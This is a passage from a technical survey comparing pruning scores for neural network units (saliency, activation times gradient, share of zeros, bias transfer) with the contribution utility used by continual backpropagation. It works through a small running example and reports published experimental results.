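The linear error gives good estimates for units 1 and 2, and these estimates would hardly change if the weights got even closer to their best values. For unit 3, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 19. On 95% of examples, units 1 and 2 determine whether the prediction is slightly too high or slightly too low, so weakening unit 3 a little increases the error on half of those examples and decreases it on the other half. Deleting unit 3 increases the error on the second half too, because it pushes the prediction far past the target, but the slope at the starting point does not reflect this.

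Mozer and Smolensky's test used a rule with an exception. The output had to be on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and another learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the linear error gave an average relevance of 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. The squared error gave 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so its error was largest on that case, which dominated the average.

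In another test, one of four inputs was enough to determine the output. The estimates correctly ranked that input as the most important, but the estimated increase in error from deleting it was 0.46, while the actual increase averaged 5.36. Estimates this rough are good enough for choosing the next unit to delete, but not for deciding whether a unit is worth keeping at all.

Trimming also sometimes helped learning. On a task that uses two inputs to select one of four other inputs, networks with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and lost the four least relevant, one at a time, never failed. The comparison did not include networks that lost four units at random, so the benefit may have come mainly from having spare units early in training.

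### Activation times gradient

*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, a 2016 paper from Molchanov's group, returned to the same derivative for image classifiers. These networks apply each small detector at many positions in an image, and the outputs of all its copies form a feature map. Deleting the detector removes the whole map, so the paper treats it as one unit. If $z_m$ is the output at position $m$ and there are $M$ positions, the score on one example is

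$$\left|\frac1M\sum_m z_m\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}\right| .$$

The method then averages the scores over examples. Apart from the division by $M$, the quantity inside the absolute value bars is the derivative with respect to a gate on the feature map. The method differs from Mozer and Smolensky's mainly in using the ordinary training loss and taking the absolute value on each example.

The paper compared this score with the absolute change in loss measured after deleting each feature map. The table gives the average rank correlations within layers. AlexNet and VGG-16 are image classifiers, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. The networks for the bird and flower tasks were trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the narrower task.

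| Network and task | Weight size | Mean output | Standard deviation of output | Share of zeros | Optimal Brain Damage | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
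| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Activation times gradient agrees best with the measurements on all four adapted networks. On ImageNet it only ties with Optimal Brain Damage, and weight size does almost as well. Scores based on outputs alone do fairly well on the adapted networks but are nearly useless on ImageNet. This may be because an adapted network still has detectors for things that never appear in pictures of birds or flowers, and a low output is a good sign of such a detector.

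When units from all layers were compared together, the correlation for activation times gradient fell to between 0.02 and 0.37. Dividing each layer's scores by the square root of their sum of squares raised it to between 0.55 and 0.78. Dividing by $M$ may partly explain the low correlations before this rescaling, because deleting a map changes all of its positions together, and maps differ in size from layer to layer.

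In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues replaced this correction with actual gates, scoring each unit by the squared derivative of its gate. They tested it on three larger classifiers against the measured effect of deleting each unit. These are the rank correlations across all layers:

| Network | Weight size | 2016 score | Squared gate derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.287 | 0.965 |
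| VGG11 | 0.812 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.472 | 0.932 |

So a slope can rank the units of a trained network very well, but how well depends on where the gate is. These networks contain batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output to a standard mean and spread. In one set of layers in a smaller network, moving the gate from after normalization to before it reduced the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275. This is probably because normalization undoes a small change in scale, so the slope at the earlier gate is close to zero even for an important unit.

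Molchanov and colleagues also found that a high correlation does not guarantee good pruning. In the smaller network, Optimal Brain Damage reached a correlation of 0.901 but pruned poorly without retraining. They had squared its estimates to compute the correlation but used the signed estimates to prune. Some estimated curvatures were negative, so pruning began with units that had large negative scores.

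### Scores from the output alone

A unit's outputs are available after the forward pass, so a score based on them needs no derivatives. In *Network Trimming*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) proposed scoring a unit by the share of its outputs that are zero, which they call the average percentage of zeros. They ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through VGG-16 and counted each ReLU unit's zeros over all images and positions. In 631 units, more than 90% of the outputs were zero. The average share of zeros per layer was 31% in one early layer and 93% in the last convolutional layer.

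The method deletes the units whose share of zero outputs is more than one standard deviation above the layer's average, retrains the network, and repeats. After six rounds on two layers of VGG-16, the network had 2.59 times fewer parameters, and its top-five accuracy had risen from 88.4% to 89.8%. However, the reported accuracy of the unpruned network is the same before and after the retraining stage, which suggests that only the pruned networks were trained further. The extra training could account for some or all of the improvement.

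The score is reliable for a unit that always outputs zero, because the deletion cost is then zero whatever the outgoing weights. For other units, the share of zeros is weak evidence of how much the unit matters when it is active. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 10 on 1% of examples and zero on the rest, with an outgoing weight of 1 to a linear output. Under the conditions of the running example, its deletion cost is $\tfrac12\cdot0.01\cdot10^2=0.5$, the same as for unit 1, which is never zero. Mozer and Smolensky's exception unit was likewise necessary, but only in rare cases.

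Hu and colleagues also tried restarting a pruned digit classifier from new random weights. One layer of the original network had 33 units whose activations were more than 90% zeros. The layer had no such units after the first round of pruning and retraining from the surviving weights, but it had 40 when they trained a network of almost the same size from scratch. New random weights evidently do not guarantee active units, though restarting a whole network changes much more than replacing a few units.

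### Moving the average output into a bias

A hidden unit can score highly even when a bias could replace it. We can add a fourth hidden unit to the running example that always outputs 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2, and raise every target by 2 so that the network still fits the data. Deleting this unit shifts every prediction by 2 and raises the loss by 2, far more than deleting any of the others. The unit also has the highest saliency, the highest mean output, and the highest product of average absolute output and outgoing weight, which contribution utility is based on. But if the output unit has a bias, raising that bias by 2 replaces the fourth unit exactly.

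The same adjustment partly compensates for units that vary. When unit $i$ goes, each consumer $k$ loses $w_{ki}h_i$ from its total. Adding the average loss to the consumer's bias,

$$b_k\leftarrow b_k+w_{ki}\,\overline{h_i},$$

means that it loses only the variation around the average. For a linear output with squared error, at a minimum that includes the bias, the cost of deletion falls from $\tfrac12w_i^2\,\overline{h_i^2}$ to

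$$\tfrac12\,w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(h_i).$$

The difference is $\tfrac12w_i^2\,\overline{h_i}^{\,2}$, the part due to the unit's average output.

| Hidden unit | Output | Outgoing weight | Deletion cost | Cost with bias transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ±1 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 3 | ±0.2 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | always 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first three units have a mean activation of zero, so bias transfer doesn't change the effect of deleting them. Deleting the fourth would otherwise increase the error the most, but with bias transfer it adds no error. Bias transfer is a restricted form of Optimal Brain Surgeon's adjustment, in which only the biases of the units that receive the deleted unit's output may change.

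Mozer and Smolensky mentioned in passing that a bias could replace a nearly constant unit. Thimm and Fiesler (1995), in *Evaluating Pruning Methods*, tested the idea on connections. The method multiplies each connection's input by its weight, deletes the connection whose product varies least over the training set, and adds that product's average to the receiving unit's bias. In a 1997 report, *Pruning of Neural Networks*, Thimm and Fiesler credited the method to Sietsma and Dow.

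Thimm and Fiesler's 1995 comparison used about 20,000 simulations on nine datasets. Deleting the connections with the least variation or those with the smallest weights, both with bias transfer, usually left smaller networks than Karnin's score or a connection version of Mozer and Smolensky's score. The networks left by those two scores were often at least twice as large. Neither variation nor weight size was better overall, and all the methods led to similar average performance on new data. The networks had no hidden layers, and Thimm and Fiesler retrained them between deletions, which would have let the biases adjust anyway.

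More recent methods apply the transfer to whole units. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) defines a unit's score as the change in loss when its average output replaces its actual output. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes the units whose outputs vary least and moves their averages into the next layer's biases, which reduces the need for retraining. But variance alone ignores the outgoing weights, so it cannot distinguish unit 1 from unit 2.

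*STADE* (2025) makes the corresponding change to Wanda's connection score. According to its analysis, weight size times input size is the right measure when a layer has no bias and its inputs average zero. If the bias can change, the input's standard deviation should replace its size. This lowers the score of unit 4's connection from the highest of the four to zero.

The calculation is exact only under the conditions above. The transfer preserves the average of a consumer's total, but not necessarily the average of its output. Suppose a ReLU consumer has no bias and a single input, which is +1 or −1 equally often and arrives through a weight of 1. Its output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, averaging 0.5. The input averages zero, so there is nothing to transfer, and after the deletion the consumer always outputs 0.

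A network that is still learning may also break the conditions. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) examines when the average is the best constant replacement and when variance gives the right ranking. The simplest case requires the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output to be zero on every example. If the slopes only average zero, the average output is still the best constant, but the estimated change in loss has an extra term that depends on how the slope and the output vary together. Ranking by variance is then correct only if that term is zero.

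A bias can replace only the constant part of a unit's output, not the part that another unit duplicates, as with units 1 and 2. *Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) criticizes unit scores for ignoring this redundancy. Its method transforms the layer so that the units to be deleted no longer share importance with the units that remain.

Ranking units by how much deletion raises the loss would replace unit 4 last, while ranking them by the increase that remains after bias transfer would replace it first. The second ranking is safe only if the program makes the transfer. If it just gives unit 4 new incoming weights and sets its outgoing weight to zero, the loss immediately rises by 2, and gradient descent has to relearn the missing constant.

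## Continual backpropagation and its contribution utility

Continual backpropagation trains a network by ordinary gradient descent and occasionally replaces the hidden unit that seems to contribute least. It grew out of generate-and-test, a method that *Representation Search through Generate and Test* (Mahmood and Sutton, 2013) proposed for much simpler networks.

Generate-and-test uses a generator to create hidden units with random incoming weights and a tester to rank the existing units and remove the worst. *Investigating Generate and Test for Online Representation Search with Softmax Outputs* (Elsayed, 2022) describes the method as continually replacing the least useful features, or hidden units, with new ones.

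Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021) report in *Continual Backprop* that the original method worked only for networks with one hidden layer, a single output, and linear threshold hidden units, which output 1 when their total input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They also attribute a score based on weight size to Mahmood and Sutton. This score makes sense for threshold units because a unit that outputs 1 adds exactly its outgoing weight to the prediction, so the score ignores only how often the unit is on. The outputs of ReLU or tanh units also differ in size, so weight size can mislead, as it did for unit 3 of the running example. In a deeper network, a unit also has many outgoing weights, which the score has to combine.

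### One update, step by step

Continual backpropagation removes these restrictions. For each example or batch, the algorithm in the 2024 paper by Dohare and colleagues does the following:

1. It runs the network forwards and backwards, and gradient descent changes all the weights.
2. In each hidden layer, it adds 1 to every unit's age and updates every unit's score.
3. It counts the eligible units, those whose age exceeds the maturity threshold $m$, and adds $\rho$ times this count to a running counter for the layer. Here $\rho$ is the replacement rate.
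4. If the counter exceeds 1, it selects the eligible unit with the lowest score.
5. It draws new incoming weights for that unit from the same distribution as the network's starting weights, and sets the outgoing weights to zero.
6. It sets the unit's age and score to zero and subtracts 1 from the counter.

(In step 4, the published listing just says to find the unit with the smallest utility. Taken literally, that would select the newest units, but the accompanying text restricts replacement to mature ones.)

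The counter allows for replacement rates that amount to a small fraction of a unit per update. In one of the experiments, the last hidden layer had 512 units and the rate was $10^{-5}$, so the counter grew by

$$512\times10^{-5}=0.00512$$

per update and reached 1 after about 200 updates. This seems very slow, but the training run lasted about 1.05 million updates, enough for some 5,300 replacements in that layer. Spread evenly, they would have replaced every unit ten times.

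If the network learns with Adam, the optimizer keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and squared gradients, and uses them to set the size of the next step. A new weight should not inherit the old weight's averages, so Dohare and colleagues reset them to zero, along with the step count that Adam uses to correct them.

### Zero outgoing weights and the maturity threshold

A new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it initially adds nothing to the totals of the units it feeds. Replacing unit 3 in the running example therefore raises the loss by 0.18, the same as removing it. If the new unit output +1 or −1 at random and started with an outgoing weight of 0.5, the loss would rise by 0.305.

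Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, any score that multiplies by them ranks the unit last. Without protection, the algorithm would choose it again at the next replacement and might never replace the other units. The maturity threshold gives the new unit time to learn. It needs this time because only its outgoing weights can change at first. The slope of the loss with respect to an incoming weight contains the outgoing weights as factors, so it is zero as long as they are all zero.

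How much time a new unit needs also depends on how quickly its score adjusts. The score is a running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each update. If a new unit contributed at a constant level from the start, its score would be only 63% of that level after 100 updates, but over 99.99% after 1,000. The 2024 algorithm does not correct for this bias, so with a threshold of 100, new units are at a disadvantage. The 2023 preprint removes the bias by dividing its running averages by $1-\eta^{a}$, where $\eta$ is 0.99 and $a$ is the unit's age.

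### The contribution utility

The score in the 2024 paper is the contribution utility. Write $h_i$ for the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ki}$ for the weight of its connection to consumer $k$. At each update,

$$u_i\leftarrow \eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ki}| .$$

Dohare and colleagues reason that a consumer sums the contributions from all its inputs, so larger contributions can outweigh a small one. The score needs no derivatives and uses outputs that the forward pass has already computed.

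In the running example, the contribution utilities are $1\times1=1$, $1\times1.2=1.2$ and $0.2\times3=0.6$. Unit 3 would be replaced first, and deleting it also raises the loss least. Deleting a unit raises the loss by half the square of its contribution utility, which gives 0.5, 0.72 and 0.18. This holds because the network has a single linear output and fits its data, and because each unit's output has constant magnitude.

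If the size varies, a unit that is rarely active gets too low a score. For example, the earlier ReLU unit that outputs 10 on 1% of examples and has an outgoing weight of 1 has a deletion cost of 0.5, the same as unit 1, but its average contribution is only 0.1. The score also fluctuates when the network learns from one example at a time. About 5% of the time, the unit will have been inactive for at least 300 examples, and by then its last activation adds only 0.005 to its score. The algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score at the moment of replacement, so it tends to replace units like this one while they are inactive.

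When units feed different numbers of consumers, they can have the same contribution utility but different deletion costs. The earlier unit that feeds two linear outputs with weights 1 and 2 has a utility of 3 and a deletion cost of 2.5. With one outgoing weight of 3, its utility would be the same, but its deletion cost would be 4.5. Deeper in a network, the utility also depends on the scale of the consumers. Multiplying a ReLU consumer's incoming weights and bias by five and dividing its outgoing weights by five leaves the predictions unchanged, but makes the consumer add five times as much to the utility of every unit that feeds it.

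Continual backpropagation compares units only within a layer, so it avoids the differences in scale between layers that affect many pruning scores. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their utility measure does not account for a unit's effect on the network's overall function, and suggest propagating utility backwards from the loss instead.

The score also does not use the target. Suppose the task changes and unit 2 becomes irrelevant, so that the new target is $h_1+3h_3$. The prediction now contains an unwanted $1.2\,h_2$. Deleting unit 2 would reduce the loss from 0.72 to zero, yet its contribution utility is still 1.2, the highest of the three. Gradient descent will eventually shrink the weight on $h_2$ and therefore the score, but just after the change the ranking reflects the old task. With hundreds of updates between replacements, this delay may do little harm.

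### Mean correction and adaptation utility

The versions of 2021 and 2023 used a more elaborate score. Because a bias can replace the constant part of a unit's output, the mean-corrected contribution utility counts only the variation around a running average $\hat f_i$:

$$z_i\leftarrow \eta\,z_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i-\hat f_i|\sum_k|w_{ki}| .$$

The table includes the fourth unit from the previous section, which always outputs 1.

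| Hidden unit | Output | Outgoing weight | Contribution utility | Mean-corrected | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ±1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | ±0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 4 | always 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The correction moves unit 4 from last to first in the replacement order, but replacing that unit is safe only with bias transfer. Dohare and colleagues say in the text of their 2023 preprint that they make this transfer, but their algorithm listing omits it. Without the transfer, the plain score is safer, though it keeps a unit that a bias could replace.

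The correction probably matters more for tanh units than for ReLU units. A dormant ReLU unit outputs zero, so both scores rank it at the bottom. A tanh unit stops learning when its output gets stuck near +1 or −1, and the plain score can rank such a unit highly. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood found that ordinary backpropagation pushed almost 90% of the tanh units in a small network beyond ±0.9. Mean correction lowers the scores of units that stay at one extreme, but not of units that jump between the two.

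The second addition, adaptation utility, is the inverse of the size of the unit's incoming weights. The two parts are multiplied together:

$$y_i=\frac{|h_i-\hat f_i|\sum_k|w_{ki}|}{\sum_j|w_{ij}|},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The overall utility is a running average of $y_i$. The argument for the division is that Adam limits how far a weight can move in one update, so a unit with small incoming weights can change what it computes more quickly.

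The overall utility also increases with the unit's ability to learn later, which the pruning scores leave out, so it no longer estimates how much deleting the unit would raise the present loss. Its drawback is that it depends on how the unit is scaled. If unit 3 is linear, rescaling it by a factor of five in the same way as the ReLU consumer above leaves its contribution utility at 0.6 but cuts its overall utility to a fifth.

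The 2024 paper uses the plain contribution utility, without mean correction or adaptation utility, and gives no reason for the change. Results from one version of the algorithm therefore may not apply to the other.

### The supposed origin in pruning

The 2023 preprint states that the same measure of connection utility had already been proposed for pruning, and cites Network Trimming by Hu and colleagues. Network Trimming does not contain that measure. It scores a unit by how often its output is zero and explicitly disregards the unit's connection weights. Both measures rank a unit that never activates as the least useful, but their rankings otherwise have little in common. In the running example, Network Trimming's measure would give all three units the same score, because none of them ever outputs zero.

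The statement also appears in the 2021 version, but the corresponding passage of the 2024 paper omits it. The contribution utility more closely resembles the pruning method that Thimm and Fiesler tested in 1995, which ranks connections by how much the product of input and weight varies. The preprint cites Thimm and Fiesler only for the bias transfer. Wanda, a pruning method for language models, multiplies weight size by input size much as the plain score does, but it appeared two years after the first version of continual backpropagation.

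### Results on changing data

Continual ImageNet is a long series of tasks in which a network learns to tell two classes of photograph apart. Dohare and colleagues took images from 1,000 classes, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and drew a new pair of classes for each task. In each task, the network made 250 training passes over 1,200 images and then classified 200 new ones. It had three convolutional layers, which apply small detectors across the image, followed by three ordinary layers. At each change of task, the experimenters set the incoming weights of the two output units to zero, which signals the start of a new task.

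With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layer. Continual backpropagation was more accurate on the 5,000th task than on the first. Its best replacement rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, which amounts to about 110 replacements per task in a layer of 128 units.

Methods that don't replace units also worked. Weight decay alone kept improving the network's performance over 5,000 tasks, and so did Shrink and Perturb, which combines weight decay with small random changes to all the weights. Continual backpropagation beat both. Training a new network for each task would have given almost the same final accuracy, but on the 5,000th task the new network needed about 125 passes to reach its best accuracy, while continual backpropagation needed ten. Continual backpropagation had evidently kept units that were useful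 for later tasks.

Online Permuted MNIST uses 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It has 800 tasks, each of which rearranges the pixels of every image using a single new permutation. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units trains on each image once per task, and its accuracy on a task is the share of images it classifies correctly as they arrive. Under ordinary backpropagation, accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. With the largest step size, up to 25% of the units were dormant by the end.

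Continual backpropagation showed no such decline over a wide range of replacement rates. It had almost no dormant units, the weights stopped growing, and the units' outputs remained diverse. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, it replaced one unit per layer every 500 images, or 120 units per layer in each task. Shrink and Perturb almost eliminated the decline but was more sensitive to its settings.

The third experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An 18-layer network started with five classes and received five more at a time, training for 200 passes after each addition. The old images stayed in the training set, so forgetting had little effect. Because the task gets harder as classes are added, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but reduced accuracy after 40 classes.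 With all 100 classes, the standard network's accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch. Shrink and Perturb reduced this deficit, and continual backpropagation eliminated it, reaching a final accuracy of 76.13%.

In the last main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every two million steps, so it had to keep adjusting its gait. Standard PPO did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. Better settings for the Adam optimizer helped, but performance still declined. Weight decay, with or without continual backpropagation, largely prevented the decline.

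When friction stayed constant for 50 million steps, standard PPO improved for about three million and then collapsed. After 20 million, the robot failed in every attempt. With continual backpropagation and slight weight decay, PPO kept improving throughout. Weight decay alone prevented the collapse only when it was ten times as strong, and that kept the weights so small that the robot never settled on a good gait. For these tasks, Dohare and colleagues report continual backpropagation only with weight decay, because without the decay the results depended heavily on the settings. The ant results therefore support the combination rather than replacement alone.

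The paper also includes a preliminary comparison with ReDo, another method that reinitializes selected units. On the ant task, ReDo with weight decay performed much better than standard PPO but worse than PPO with weight decay alone. ReDo differs from continual backpropagation in its score and also in when and how it reinitializes units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the score.

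### Comparing the score with random choice

None of these results shows that the choice of score matters, because replacing units at random might have worked as well. Dohare and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the 2023 preprint, using Slowly-Changing Regression, a problem small enough to run many times.

The learner is a network that predicts a number from about 20 inputs, each 0 or 1. Fifteen of the inputs stay fixed except that one of them, chosen at random, flips every 10,000 examples. The others take new random values on every example. A fixed network with 100 hidden threshold units computes the correct answer. The learner has only five hidden units, so it can never match that network and has to keep adjusting its approximation as the inputs change. Its hidden units use tanh, and it trains with Adam at a step size of 0.01.

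Continual backpropagation was run with six scores, each over a range of replacement rates. Each score except the random one is a running average of the quantity shown.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Random | a new random number between 0 and 1 at every step |
| Weight magnitude | total size of the outgoing weights |
| Contribution | size of the output times total size of the outgoing weights |
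| Mean-corrected contribution | the same, counting only variation around the average output |
| Adaptation | inverse of the total size of the incoming weights |
| Overall | mean-corrected contribution times adaptation |

The overall utility had the lowest error, significantly lower than random choice or weight magnitude, so the choice of score matters, at least in this network. Mean-corrected contribution came second. The 2024 paper later used the plain contribution utility, which was not among the best two.

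Replacing the wrong unit is unusually harmful when there are only five hidden units. Random selection picks the most valuable unit one time in five, and every replacement removes a fifth of a hidden layer that was already too small. In a layer of 2,000 units, most random replacements would remove a unit the network could easily do without, so a good score might help less.

It could also grow, because a large network may contain many dormant units, which random selection is slow to find. With 2,000 units and a replacement every 500 examples, random selection would take a million examples on average to replace a given dormant unit, or about 17 tasks of Online Permuted MNIST. Any score that includes the unit's output ranks it first for replacement. Weight magnitude does not, because the outgoing weights of a ReLU unit that always outputs zero have zero gradient and so keep their size. If finding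 dormant units is the main benefit of scoring, a much simpler score might do just as well, but we can't tell from the five-unit test.

The test also suited the overall utility because the learner used Adam and tanh hidden units. The argument for adaptation utility depends on how Adam limits its steps, and mean correction detects tanh units whose output is constant. No comparable test used ReLU units with plain gradient descent, the combination in Online Permuted MNIST.

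A second test compared the two best scores on a larger problem, an earlier version of the ant task in which friction changed every ten million steps. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and were again trained with Adam. Both scores did far better than PPO without replacement, and the overall utility did significantly better than mean-corrected contribution, especially towards the end. This extends the evidence for adaptation utility to a bigger network. However, the test included no score based on gradients or curvature. It also did not include random replacement, so the preprint's only evidence that scoring beats random choice comes from the network with five hidden units.

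### Later changes to the formula and the schedule

Other researchers have adopted the contribution utility, sometimes with changes. Shao, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *CBPNet*, add a small trainable block to a large image model whose own weights stay fixed, and use continual backpropagation inside the block. Their formula takes the absolute value after adding up the outgoing weights:

$$u_i\leftarrow\eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\,\Bigl|\sum_k w_{ki}\Bigr| .$$

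This small change in notation allows positive and negative weights to cancel. If a unit outputs +1 or −1 and has outgoing weights of 1 and −1, its contribution utility is 2 in the original formula and 0 in the new one. If those weights lead to two separate linear outputs with squared error, deleting the unit from a network that fits its data raises the loss by 1, so a score of 0 is wrong.

When hidden units feed a classifier's outputs directly, the new formula can rank them in the wrong order. A unit that raises the total for one class and lowers it for another helps the classifier distinguish the two, but its weights cancel in the score. A unit that adds the same amount to every class has no effect on the predicted probabilities, but all its weights count towards its score.

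Weights that cancel in the sum occasionally cancel in the network too. If both consumers are linear and feed the same output with the same weight, the contributions 1 and −1 cancel, and deleting the unit doesn't change the output. The formula is right in this case only by luck, because it doesn't include what the consumers do next. With many consumers and weights of random sign, the score depends largely on which signs the weights happen to have. For 100 independent weights centred on zero, the sum is typically about a tenth of the sum of their absolute values.

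Shao and colleagues describe the sum as the unit's collective influence on the next layer and do not discuss the difference from the original, so the change may be a slip. Their experiments do not test it. On two benchmarks with ten tasks each, they compared a model that had the block with one that did not:

| Benchmark | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 85.30% | 86.31% |
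| Split ImageNet-R | 68.13% | 69.41% |

(Their main results give 67.74% for the second baseline.) The block adds trainable layers as well as replacement, and the comparison does not include the same block without replacement, so the extra layers alone might account for the gain. With a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$, a layer of 100 units would replace only one unit every 1,000 updates.

Su, Dai and Zhang (2025), in *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits*, keep the original formula but raise the replacement rate when the networks' predictions start to get worse. Their networks recommend items to users whose tastes shift over time. In each round, the program adds the error in the predicted response, less a small allowance, to a running total. The replacement rate rises gradually as the total climbs above its lowest point so far, and jumps to its maximum once the climb passes a threshold.

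Su and colleagues added this method to four recommendation algorithms and tested them on six datasets. It reduced regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best item, in all 24 cases, by up to 12.8% over 10,000 rounds. In the one dataset where they counted replacements, these occurred in only 2.6% to 7.2% of rounds. Each algorithm was compared with the same algorithm without replacement, so the results show the benefit of replacing units but don't isolate the benefit of the score.

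One of their further tests does examine the score. They varied $\eta$, the fraction of the old score kept at each update, from 0.1 to 0.9 for one algorithm on one dataset. The highest value gave the lowest regret. At 0.1, when the latest round supplies 90% of the score, the algorithm did worse than with no replacement at all, so a noisy ranking of units can evidently cancel the benefit of replacing them.

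## Optimal Brain Damage scores in a network that is still learning

Near the end of their 2023 preprint, Dohare and colleagues propose adapting pruning scores to choose which units to replace, and cite Optimal Brain Damage as one of three starting points. Such a score could be less heuristic than their own and could account for how downstream units use a unit's output. Elsayed made a similar suggestion a year earlier, but noted that pruning methods typically need a trained network and stored data.

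Neither work explains how to adapt the scores to a network that is still learning. The main obstacle is that Optimal Brain Damage assumes training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true when the data keep changing.

### Saliency and contribution utility

The two scores have more in common than their derivations suggest. On a single example, the second derivative for a connection is the consumer's curvature times the squared input. Write $h_i$ for the output of unit $i$, $w_{ki}$ for its weight to consumer $k$, and $\kappa_k$ for the curvature of the loss with respect to that consumer's total. The saliencies of the unit's outgoing connections add up to

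$$\tfrac12\sum_k \kappa_k\,(w_{ki}h_i)^2 ,$$

while the contribution utility is a running average of

$$\sum_k |w_{ki}h_i| .$$

Optimal Brain Damage's saliency and continual backpropagation's contribution utility both start from the product of a weight and the output it multiplies. Saliency squares this product and multiplies it by the receiving unit's curvature, whereas contribution utility takes its absolute value and weights all receiving units equally. A program that already runs continual backpropagation would need only one more number per receiving unit, the curvature, to compute the saliency.

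Squaring matters when a unit's output varies. Contribution utility is too low for the ReLU unit that is active on only 1% of examples, but the unit's average saliency equals the increase in loss from deleting it, which is 0.5.

The curvature matters in the earlier layers. Suppose the hidden units of the running example are linear, and two units in an earlier layer feed them. One adds +0.1 or −0.1 to the total input of unit 1, and the other adds the same amount to the total input of unit 3. Both have a contribution utility of 0.1. But unit 3 multiplies its input by 3 on the way to the output, so deleting the unit that feeds it raises the loss by 0.045, nine times the 0.005 increase from deleting the other. The saliencies equal these increases exactly.

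Curvature also removes the dependence on scale. Rescaling a ReLU consumer by a factor of five changes the contribution utility of the units that feed it, but not their saliency. This is because the squared product rises by a factor of 25 and the curvature falls by the same factor. A unit gets no saliency for feeding a consumer that always outputs zero, but can still get a large contribution utility from it.

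### When the target changes

Suppose the task changes so that the best value for the weight on unit 3 is 6, while its current value is 3. The loss as a function of this weight becomes $\tfrac12\cdot0.04\,(w_3-6)^2$. This loss is 0.18 at the current weight and 0.72 at zero, so deleting the connection raises it by 0.54. If the best value is instead 0, deleting the connection lowers the loss from 0.18 to zero.

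The saliency is 0.18 in both cases because neither the weight nor the curvature has changed. The contribution utility is also 0.6 in both. The cases differ in the slope $g$, which Optimal Brain Damage assumes to be zero. It is −0.12 in the first case and +0.12 in the second.

| Best value of weight 3 | Slope term $-gw$ | Saliency | Sum | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
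| 6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

Adding the slope term corrects the saliency exactly, at almost no extra cost.

It can also change which unit gets deleted. When the weight should be 6, unit 3 has the lowest saliency, so a program that uses saliency to choose would delete it, even though deleting unit 1 would raise the loss slightly less, by 0.5. Once gradient descent has brought the weight to 6, units 2 and 3 are the two most valuable, and deleting either one would raise the loss by 0.72.

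However, the slope term is a poor substitute for the saliency. Units 1 and 2 are already at their best weights, so their slope terms average zero. This makes them look less useful than unit 3, whose weight is still moving toward 6.

The sum is exact here because the squared error is quadratic in the outgoing weights. Adding the slope term does not correct errors caused by changing curvature. The tanh unit with a weight of 2 was at a minimum, so its slope term is zero and its saliency is still too low by a factor of 46.

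### Negative curvature

Pruners can treat negative curvature as a nuisance and use the Levenberg-Marquardt approximation, which omits the terms that cause it. But those terms may contain useful information while a network is still learning.

The table compares two targets for a tanh output unit with a single incoming weight of 1.47 and an input of 1. The unit outputs 0.9, and the loss is half the squared error.

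| Target | $-gw$ plus full curvature term | $-gw$ plus simplified curvature term | Deletion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.20 | −0.49 | −1.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

The curvature is negative for both targets. With a target of −1, the weight is very harmful. The full estimate comes close to the actual effect of deleting it, while the simplified estimate misses more than half of that effect. With a target of 0.6, the weight is only slightly too large, but both estimates wrongly predict that deleting it would help, and the full estimate is further off. A negative score can therefore come from either a harmful weight or a useful one that needs a small correction. The problem mostly disappears in ReLU networks, whose units have no curvature of their own.

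### Noisy estimates and new units

A continual learner may see each example only once, so it has to use a running average over recent examples instead of an average over a training set.

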